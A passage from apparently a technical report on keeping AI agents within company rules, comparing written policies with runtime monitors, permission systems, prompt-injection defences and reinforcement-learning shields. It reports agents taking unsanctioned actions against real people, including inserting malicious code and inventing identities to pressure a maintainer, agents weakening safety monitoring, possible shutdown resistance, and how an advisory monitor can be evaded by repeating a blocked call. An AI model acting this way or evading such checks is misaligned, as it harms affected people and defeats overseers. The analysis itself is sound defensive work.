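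This study covers one system, tested by its builder with simulated requests and no real coding agent. Checkpoints also agree more easily when they all consult the same service. A company that writes its change window separately into three products has less reason to expect consistent decisions.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

The earlier point that an ordinary monitor can enforce safety properties but not open-ended duties rests on a proof in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The proof covers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or might have done instead.

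A rule must therefore meet three conditions before this kind of monitor can enforce it:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It changes state when the program first reads a file, and after that it halts the program if it tries to send a message.

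Duties fail the condition about repair. Let τ be the steps so far, σ any continuation, and P̂ the monitor's test of whether a run is acceptable. The condition is then

if P̂(τ) is false, P̂(τσ) is false for every σ.

Suppose a company requires its agent to notify a customer after deploying a new version of that customer's service. Just after the deployment, the customer hasn't been notified yet. If the monitor counts this as a violation, the condition implies that even a prompt notification can't repair it, so the monitor would have to block every deployment. If the monitor doesn't, the agent can put off the notification indefinitely.

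Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" isn't a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set time" is. Similarly, "notify the customer within an hour" is a safety property, because the violation is definite once an hour has passed without a notification.

That still doesn't make the rule enforceable. Schneider notes that monitors can't enforce every safety property. A deadline can be an example, because a monitor can refuse an action but can't keep time from passing. If it halts the agent after 60 minutes, the customer still hasn't heard anything, and now the agent can't send the message. The company would do better to have the monitor refuse the deployment until somebody has scheduled the notification.

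### Monitors that can add or hold back actions

Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues studied more powerful monitors, which they call edit automata, that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert actions on its behalf. They proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property, some duties, and some rules that combine the two.

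An editing monitor could send customers a standard notification as soon as the deployment succeeded. Or it could hold the deployment until the agent had also proposed a notification, and then release both in the right order.

The second method has a practical problem with AI agents. The mathematical model treats the program's intended actions as a given sequence, but an agent usually waits for the result of one tool call before choosing the next. An agent waiting for the result of the deployment may never propose the notification.

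Inserting the message avoids this, but the monitor then needs the customer's address, permission to write to customers, and something accurate to tell them. A standard notice that version 2.3.1 is live is easy to automate. Explaining how the new version affects this customer requires knowledge that the agent has but the monitor lacks. The theory establishes only that a monitor can make sure a message goes out, not that it can make sure the message is useful.

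### Why monitors block harmless actions

Schneider's conditions also explain some over-blocking. A company may want to stop any confidential information from leaving by email. Information has flowed from a file into an email if the email would have been different had the file contained something else. A monitor that observes a single run can't determine this, because it depends on runs that never took place.

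The monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as no outside email after reading a confidential file. That rule prevents this kind of leak, but it also blocks an email that just confirms a meeting. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid harmless behaviour and, in the extreme case, forbids everything. This is one reason the strictest rules in the FORGE experiments stopped so much ordinary work.

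Other wrong blocks come from misclassified actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a monitor that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, such as tools that delete things, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the monitor missed 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category and blocked 4% of those that didn't.

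When the monitor referred uncertain cases to a person, its miss rate fell to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so a typical collection of tools would probably produce fewer errors. But the model labels each tool only once, so if a tool can delete either a temporary file or a customer database, both calls get the same label.

Wrong blocks accumulate as a company adds monitors. Schneider shows that monitors combine neatly: if an action has to pass all of them, together they enforce all their rules. It also has to escape all their false alarms. If ten monitors each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they block

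1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A check that only compares the time with a change window adds almost nothing to this figure. The monitors to use sparingly are those that rely on a model's judgement or on a stricter substitute for the intended rule. A company might prefer to have these monitors ask a person.

### What happens when a person decides?

Yan also tested how well people do this job. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which covered a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

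Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval at each action:** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review:** A model had allowed eight actions in advance and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Rules in advance:** The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

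| | Approval at each action | Automatic review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for permission per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules beforehand blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the actions and their order. The difference from automatic review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

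The full sample wasn't completely randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rules group. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those asked at each action. Only 16 of them wrote rules, so the interval is wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points, but the effect evidently didn't come from the extra recruits.

The rule-writers mostly left decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so their results are weak evidence that deciding in advance protects people less. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

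Yan's data don't show why the rule-writers approved so much. Tiredness seems an unlikely reason, since they received fewer requests than people who were asked to approve every action. The "never" rules removed some actions that the rule-writers would probably have refused, which raised the approval rate for the rest. But this can't explain the difference in how much overreach was blocked, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

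The few rules that determined the outcome outright, "allow" and "never", did better, blocking 31 of the 46 cases of overreach they decided (67%). This isn't a fair comparison with the other groups, since participants chose where to apply those rules. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

The change window is a decisive rule, so nobody has to refuse an impatient engineer who wants to make a change at 18:30. Human approval for critical services is an "ask" rule, so how much it protects depends on the person who answers, even when the rule is written in advance.

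How well these results transfer to a company is uncertain. Participants had no real money or data at stake, and a company's rules usually come from specialists. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Among those asked about every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The experiment measured whether people kept the assistant to its assigned tasks, but going beyond them isn't always harmful.

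Participants also felt equally in control under all three systems. A company surveying its staff about their permission system could therefore get reassuring answers from people who approve most of the overreach they are shown.

Kaptein and colleagues describe further problems when a company has many agents. The agents may send more approval requests than people can properly review. A violation may also happen before the request arrives, for example if an agent combines data from both sides of an information barrier and then asks permission to email the result. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval step through a series of innocent-looking actions.

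The automatic review in Yan's experiment gives some support to Kaptein and colleagues' advice to choose carefully when to ask. The model cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 without approving any overreach itself. But participants approved 46% of the overreach it referred to them, so choosing carefully when to ask isn't enough to prevent overreach.

### Kolt's argument from agency law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) raises a broader doubt about oversight. It draws on the law on people who act for others, such as employees and trustees, and argues that none of the usual ways to control them (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) transfers easily to AI agents.

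Kolt uses "monitoring" and "enforcement" differently from most of the technical literature. Monitoring means keeping track of an agent's conduct and exposing problems, as an audit or a performance review does. Enforcement means imposing consequences afterwards, such as dismissal or a fine. Neither term refers to a component that stops an action before it runs.

Kolt argues that monitoring becomes expensive when agents work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Some of their work is also hard to judge. When an agent runs an online shop, for example, it may be impossible to tell at the time whether a decision was good. People are also poorly placed to supervise a system that they use because it outperforms them. Other AI systems could do the supervising, but they may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Monitoring in this sense only identifies problems.

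There are fewer ways to enforce rules against an AI agent than against a person. Fines and damaged reputations deter people because they care about money and standing, which an AI agent may not. Giving agents such interests could backfire, since an agent that valued its own resources would have a conflict of interest with its user. Shutting an agent down may be disruptive if important work depends on it, and Kolt adds that some agents may be able to resist shutdown. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

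Part of this argument doesn't apply to interception. A monitor can block a call whether or not the agent fears a penalty. Speed isn't much of an obstacle either, since Oathpost's median decision took under 92 milliseconds at every checkpoint, including the audit record. Opacity doesn't matter when a rule concerns observable facts. For example, a monitor can refuse a deployment at 18:30 by checking the time and the target, without knowing the agent's reasons.

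Kolt's objections apply much more strongly to log reviews, human approval, and language-model guards, which can have substantial error rates. They also apply to any goal that a company can't express as a test of a proposed action. For the online shop, a monitor can cap what the agent spends on stock each day but can't determine whether the agent is buying the right stock.

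## Which rules belong in the design, which in the monitor, and which in both?

A company can state a rule in a skill and also enforce it with a monitor. Some recent systems join the two approaches more closely. In some, the monitor's refusals include an explanation of the rules for the agent, and in others, software turns the written policy into step-by-step guidance.

### A refusal with a reason

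*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose rules are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor checks it against facts from the company's own systems and a record of earlier steps. A customer's approval counts only if it matches the exact action and hasn't been used already. Neither the agent's claim that the customer agreed nor an instruction planted in a document can satisfy the rule.

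The rules come in three kinds. A permit marks a type of action as allowed in principle, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules an action out. The monitor combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

Here ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". For the release at 18:30, the agent's deployer role could supply the permit, and the change window would be a requirement. The permit holds but the requirement fails, so the monitor refuses the call. The last condition makes the monitor fail-closed, so it also refuses any action that the rule writer forgot to permit.

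Sankar and colleagues proved that the monitor's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules, including rules about the order of past events. The proof doesn't show that the rules capture the company's written policy. An AI tool drafted the rules from that policy, and people corrected the drafts.

The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. The benchmark gives every agent its policy in writing, so the experiment tests what a monitor adds to a written rule. Each model attempted each task once without a monitor, once with a monitor that reported only that a tool call had not run, and once with a monitor that also identified the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

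| | No monitor | Bare denial | Denial with the rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | – | 34 | 48 |
| Runs that a model judge flagged for a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

At least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something without the monitor, compared with none when it was in place. Denials without an explanation lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.007). When denials came with an explanation, the drop was 1.8 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21).

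Explanations also reduced repeated attempts. Agents tried each denied action about 1.6 times on average after a bare denial and 1.4 times after an explained one. With explanations, the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Both shares are low partly because many of these actions, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket, should never run.

The evidence that explanations improve task success is weaker. The difference between 68.9% and 70.9% isn't significant (*p* = 0.13), and the largest model did worse with explanations. The explanations probably didn't cause this, because 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials involved no denial when explanations were available. With one attempt per task, luck accounts for a good deal of the variation. Still, an explanation adds little overhead, and nothing in these results suggests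 that it does harm.

A refusal can also point the agent to a permitted alternative. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks which records each value in a tool call came from. In one example, a user wants to buy a shirt again, and an advertisement instructs the agent to buy diet pills as well. The monitor blocks the second purchase and directs the agent back to the user's order history. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of planted instructions, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than with no defence. However, each task had its own rules, which a model drafted from the user's request and people checked. A company that writes one set of rules for thousands of requests can't be so specific.

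Sankar and colleagues also tried having software correct denied calls. Of the 252 calls denied because of a wrong detail, such as the account for a refund, their program found a permitted version for 88, usually within a few milliseconds. They ran this search after the trials, so they don't know whether it would have helped the agents.

### What a read-only rule costs

LEANGUARD's second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Here the monitor let agents read the customer's own records and public data but did not permit them to change anything.

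When someone gave the agent harmful instructions directly, the attack succeeded 57.9% of the time without the monitor and 5.9% with it. When the instructions were planted in tool results, the success rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The monitor blocked harmless tasks because the policy allowed no changes, not because it mistook them for attacks. Most harmless tasks in travel, finance and legal work required changes. In medicine, the monitor even stopped agents from registering patients. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely needed changes, agents still completed about 75% of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

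A read-only rule therefore works very well for an agent that only looks things up, but poorly for one that has to book flights. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their figures overstate the protection a company would get from a policy that allowed legitimate changes.

The monitor also couldn't stop harm contained in the agent's replies. Attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without the monitor. A rule about what the agent tells people needs a separate check on its replies, or must rely on instructions and training.

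### Guiding an agent through a procedure

Some rules depend on what people have said. An airline may require its agent to offer insurance and record the answer before booking. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate in *POLICYGUARD* that such procedural rules make up about two thirds of the airline policy in τ²-Bench. Their monitor is a language model that reads the whole conversation whenever the agent proposes a call that would make a change. It then allows the call or blocks it with a message naming the missing step.

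They measured the share of the 50 airline tasks that an agent solved in all four trials, a stricter test than average success. The share rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An alternative monitor made of ordinary code, which could examine only the details of the call, lowered Claude's and Gemini's results because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

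When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of their monitor, that version blocked every change in the 104 trials where a change was needed. Even a monitor with the right rule may be useless without the information needed to apply it.

This monitor still acts only when the agent proposes a change, which can be too late for a procedure with many earlier steps. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this by turning the policy into a workflow graph before any task begins. The graph contains the required steps, the branches between them and the condition for completing each step. After every customer message, a verifier model works out how far each request has progressed and gives the agent the first unfinished step. Ordinary software stores this progress, so the agent doesn't have to track it.

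The table shows the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four trials.

| | No monitor | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Shop | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Telecom accounts for about 70% of PolicyGuide's average gain. About 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy prescribe an order of steps, such as diagnosing a fault, giving an instruction and then checking the result, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. Step-by-step guidance is probably worth an extra model call per message mainly for procedures like those in telecom.

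The researchers also tested a form of governance by design, putting the whole graph into the agent's own instructions and removing the outside verifier. On 40 telecom tasks, this raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.33, while the full system reached 0.68. On 40 shop tasks, the agent scored 0.35, down from 0.58 with only the ordinary policy.

The samples are small, and a short, carefully written skill might be easier to follow than a machine-made graph. But the result is a reason not to put every branch of a procedure into a skill and expect the agent to track which step it is on. Giving the agent each step when it needs it may work better.

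PolicyGuide is advisory. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then lets later ones through until the customer writes again, so an agent can get past it by ignoring the guidance and repeating the call. A company could use this kind of guidance for the procedure and a stricter monitor for the rules that must hold.

### "By design" with an interpreter in the middle

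The word "design" can be used broadly enough to include interception. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions. The system enforces its rules at each tool call.

A model turns the user's request into a program before the agent has read any untrusted text, and separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. A document that the agent opens later can supply values to the program but can't add steps to it. The system also labels data by origin and checks those labels before each tool runs, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains.

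Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in a document and email the client a report. The document contains a planted instruction to send the report to a competitor too. The agent's program has only one email step, so it can't send a second email. The attacker could still replace the client's address in the document. To stop that, the check at the email tool has to refuse an address from an untrusted source or ask the user about it.

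CaMeL constrains the agent through both its fixed program and its checks. Neither requires the agent to know the rules, so CaMeL isn't governance by design in Bakal's sense. It is closer to the machine designer's narrow opening with a guard added.

Fixing the plan early is a constraint because, as Summers and colleagues point out, the facts that make an action safe or unsafe may emerge only during the task. Their shopping agent has to open its email for a verification code, where it encounters the planted advertisement. A fixed program should be much less of a constraint for a routine with predictable steps, such as a deployment.

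### Safe choices beforehand or corrections afterwards

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, faced a simpler version of the same choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a component called a shield, which can be placed before the agent to give it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or after the agent to check the action it has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe.

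One example is a tank that holds 100 litres of water and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve can let in up to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and the outflow during that time may be zero. At 94 litres, opening the valve could add 3 × 2 = 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks any attempt to open the valve above 93 litres.

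The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank is at 94 litres. That level is safe, but once the valve opens it may be too late to prevent an overflow. The same reasoning supports starting a canary release only when the change window leaves time to finish it.

Both kinds of shield are binding, so a list of safe actions both informs and restricts the agent. But the two placements affect learning differently. An agent may never learn to avoid mistakes that a shield always corrects, so Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the corrective shield has to stay on after training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield performed better than agents given one only after training, because the latter had sometimes learned strategies that the shield then disrupted.

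Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a corrective shield is easier to add to an existing agent than a list of safe actions, because the list requires a learning method that can accept it. They also stress that a shield protects only as well as its model of the world. If a dangerous situation is marked harmless in the model, the shield won't prevent it.

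This limits how far the idea applies to language-model agents. Software can work out which of a simulated drone's few moves on a grid are safe, but nobody can list the safe commands for a language model with a command line, because it can write any command. The nearest equivalent is to change which tools the agent has at each step. For example, a company could withhold the tool that moves all traffic to a new version until the canary release has passed.

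### Four questions for placing a rule

None of these systems includes a general method for deciding where a rule should go. The four questions below were written for this reference, based on the evidence, and nobody has tested them as a procedure.

If a program can tell from available data whether a rule has been followed, the company should normally write the check in code. If it can't, the company should consider whether it could collect the missing data. For example, a monitor needs a language model to judge from a conversation whether a customer agreed, but if the customer presses a button on a confirmation screen, code can check the stored record. Where no such change is possible, the company has to choose between a model's judgement, a person's judgement and a written instruction, all of which sometimes fail.

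Whether the company can undo a harm determines how many failures it can accept, and so whether a written rule is enough. If the harm is permanent, the company needs a binding check, a person's decision, or an agent that lacks the ability to cause it. Strictness also has drawbacks here. In a simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, a shield that tolerated no risk of a crash sent a delivery drone on a long detour, while shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk allowed a shorter route and led to higher scores. Accepting that risk would be sensible for a drone carrying a parcel but not for one carrying a passenger.

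**Does the rule forbid an action or require one?** Refusing actions isn't enough to make an agent take a required one. The company can use the workarounds already described, such as making the required action a condition of a later step. It can also use something like PolicyGuide to remind the agent at the right moment.

The company should tell an agent about a rule if knowing it would change a sensible agent's plan. A rule that gives the agent nothing to act on can be left to the monitor. For example, a monitor may check that the agent's software matches the registered version, and mentioning this check in the agent's instructions would only take up space.

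The first three questions concern how to enforce a rule, while the fourth concerns whether to state it. A rule belongs in both the design and the monitor when code can check it and the agent needs to know it to plan. Guidance on explaining a delay politely belongs in the instructions alone, since code can't judge whether an explanation is polite and a clumsy one does little damage.

### The deployment skill, rule by rule

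The table applies the four questions to the sample deployment skill's four governance constraints and to its procedure's rule that a canary release must come first. The placements are this report's own, not Bakal's.

| Rule | Can a program decide it? | Can the company undo the harm? | Forbids or requires? | Does the agent need it to plan? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer role | Yes, from the agent's identity | Usually, by rolling back | Forbids | Only to know whom to ask | Permissions, with a line in the skill |
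| Approval for Tier-1 services | It can confirm an approval, but not judge the release | Not always, since customers may lose money | Requires a step before the release | Yes, because approval takes time | Both, with a person deciding |
| Change window | Yes, from the clock | Usually, by rolling back | Forbids | Yes | Both |
| One service only | In part: the named target, but not every side effect | Usually | Forbids | Yes, if a task involves several services | Narrow credentials and the skill |
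| Canary first | Yes, from the deployment record | In part, since customers may see errors first | Requires one step before another | Yes | Both, or a single tool |

The change window is the simplest case for using both, as long as the monitor's check exempts rollbacks.

Approval needs more care than its row suggests, because the system can change after a person approves an action. If the agent obtains approval for version 2.3.1 in the evening and someone changes the code overnight, the monitor should treat the approval as void. LEANGUARD handles this by tying each confirmation to one exact action and to the state of the system when the person confirmed.

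To limit the agent to one service, the company can issue credentials that work only for the service in the request. These stop the agent from deploying a second service, but it could still release a version that breaks another one, so the company still needs the validator that checks for wider effects.

The company could make the canary rule unnecessary by replacing the separate canary and promotion tools with one release tool that runs both steps in order and stops if the new version is unhealthy. The agent would then have no way to skip the canary, and the skill would need fewer instructions. The company would give up some flexibility, for example when an engineer wants a longer canary for a risky change.

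None of the five rules ends up in the skill alone, partly because deployments leave good records that software can check. The rules for a skill that negotiates with suppliers would probably be divided quite differently.

### Removing the ability

A company can ask whether an agent needs an ability before deciding how to state or check a rule about it. Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, show what can happen when an agent has more access than its task requires.

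AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents from seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

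AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and they didn't break out of their sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes this failure of authority from a failure of containment. The agents could do more than anyone intended, and the sandbox wasn't designed to detect that.

Both kinds of governance were weak in these runs. The agents had no instructions to avoid real targets or to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with alignment training. No monitor watched the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alarm only when data was already leaving through an anonymity network.

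The incident doesn't indicate how often a deployed agent would behave this way, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. It is better evidence that AISI gave the agents much more access than they needed to download tools.

AISI's main remedies are tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. The agents used GitHub, where people both download software and propose changes to it, so a list of permitted sites that included GitHub would still have let an agent send its malicious code. A read-only store of approved tools would have given the agents the software they needed without letting them send code.

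A company also has to prevent someone from quietly restoring an ability later. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do with it. The policy for a particular agent can narrow that grant but can't widen it. *ActPlane* similarly requires that rules agents write for themselves not weaken limits set by a higher authority.

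Removing an ability from an agent works against mistakes, persuasion and deliberate evasion, even if the agent doesn't understand why it was removed. The drawback is that it also prevents useful work, as LEANGUARD's read-only test showed.

### Do two layers multiply?

If the agent has the ability and the company uses both a written rule and a monitor, multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. For the informed agent and the trained guard in AgentPolicyForge, the product is about 1.2% (14.77% × 8.22%).

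The correct formula is

P(a violation runs) = P(the agent attempts it) × P(the guard misses it, given that this agent attempted it).

Shang and colleagues didn't measure the second factor for an informed agent. It could well exceed 8.22%, because such an agent avoids the obvious violations and the rest may also be harder for the guard to catch. If both overall percentages held for the same episodes, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 8.22%.

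An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a tenth of the episodes involve an ambiguous rule. In those, the informed agent goes wrong 80% of the time and the guard misses 50% of violations. To match the overall figures, their error rates in the remaining episodes must be about 7.5% and 3.6%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the combined rate is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.075 × 0.036 ≈ 4.2%.

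This is about three and a half times the figure from simple multiplication, although neither layer has become any worse on average.

There is reason to expect shared errors here because Claude Sonnet 5 was both the agent in the experiment and the source of the guard's training labels. If it misreads a clause when acting, the guard may have learned the same misreading from those labels. Shang and colleagues also trained a guard on labels from rule-checking code. That guard did worse by itself, letting violations run in 11.40% of threat episodes. It could still work better with Sonnet 5 if it misses different cases, but only testing each combination could establish that.

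False alarms also add up. In benign episodes, the informed agent had a rejection rate of 8.79% and the guard had one of 7.48%. Together they would reject between 8.8% and 16.3%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, or about 15.6% if their mistakes were independent. A second layer can therefore nearly double the legitimate work that a company turns away.

Two layers protect best when different things cause them to fail. For example, a planted note can persuade an agent but not a monitor that only reads the clock. But if the company fills in both the agent's skill and the monitor from one calendar, and somebody enters the wrong hours there, the agent will plan a forbidden release and the monitor will allow it.
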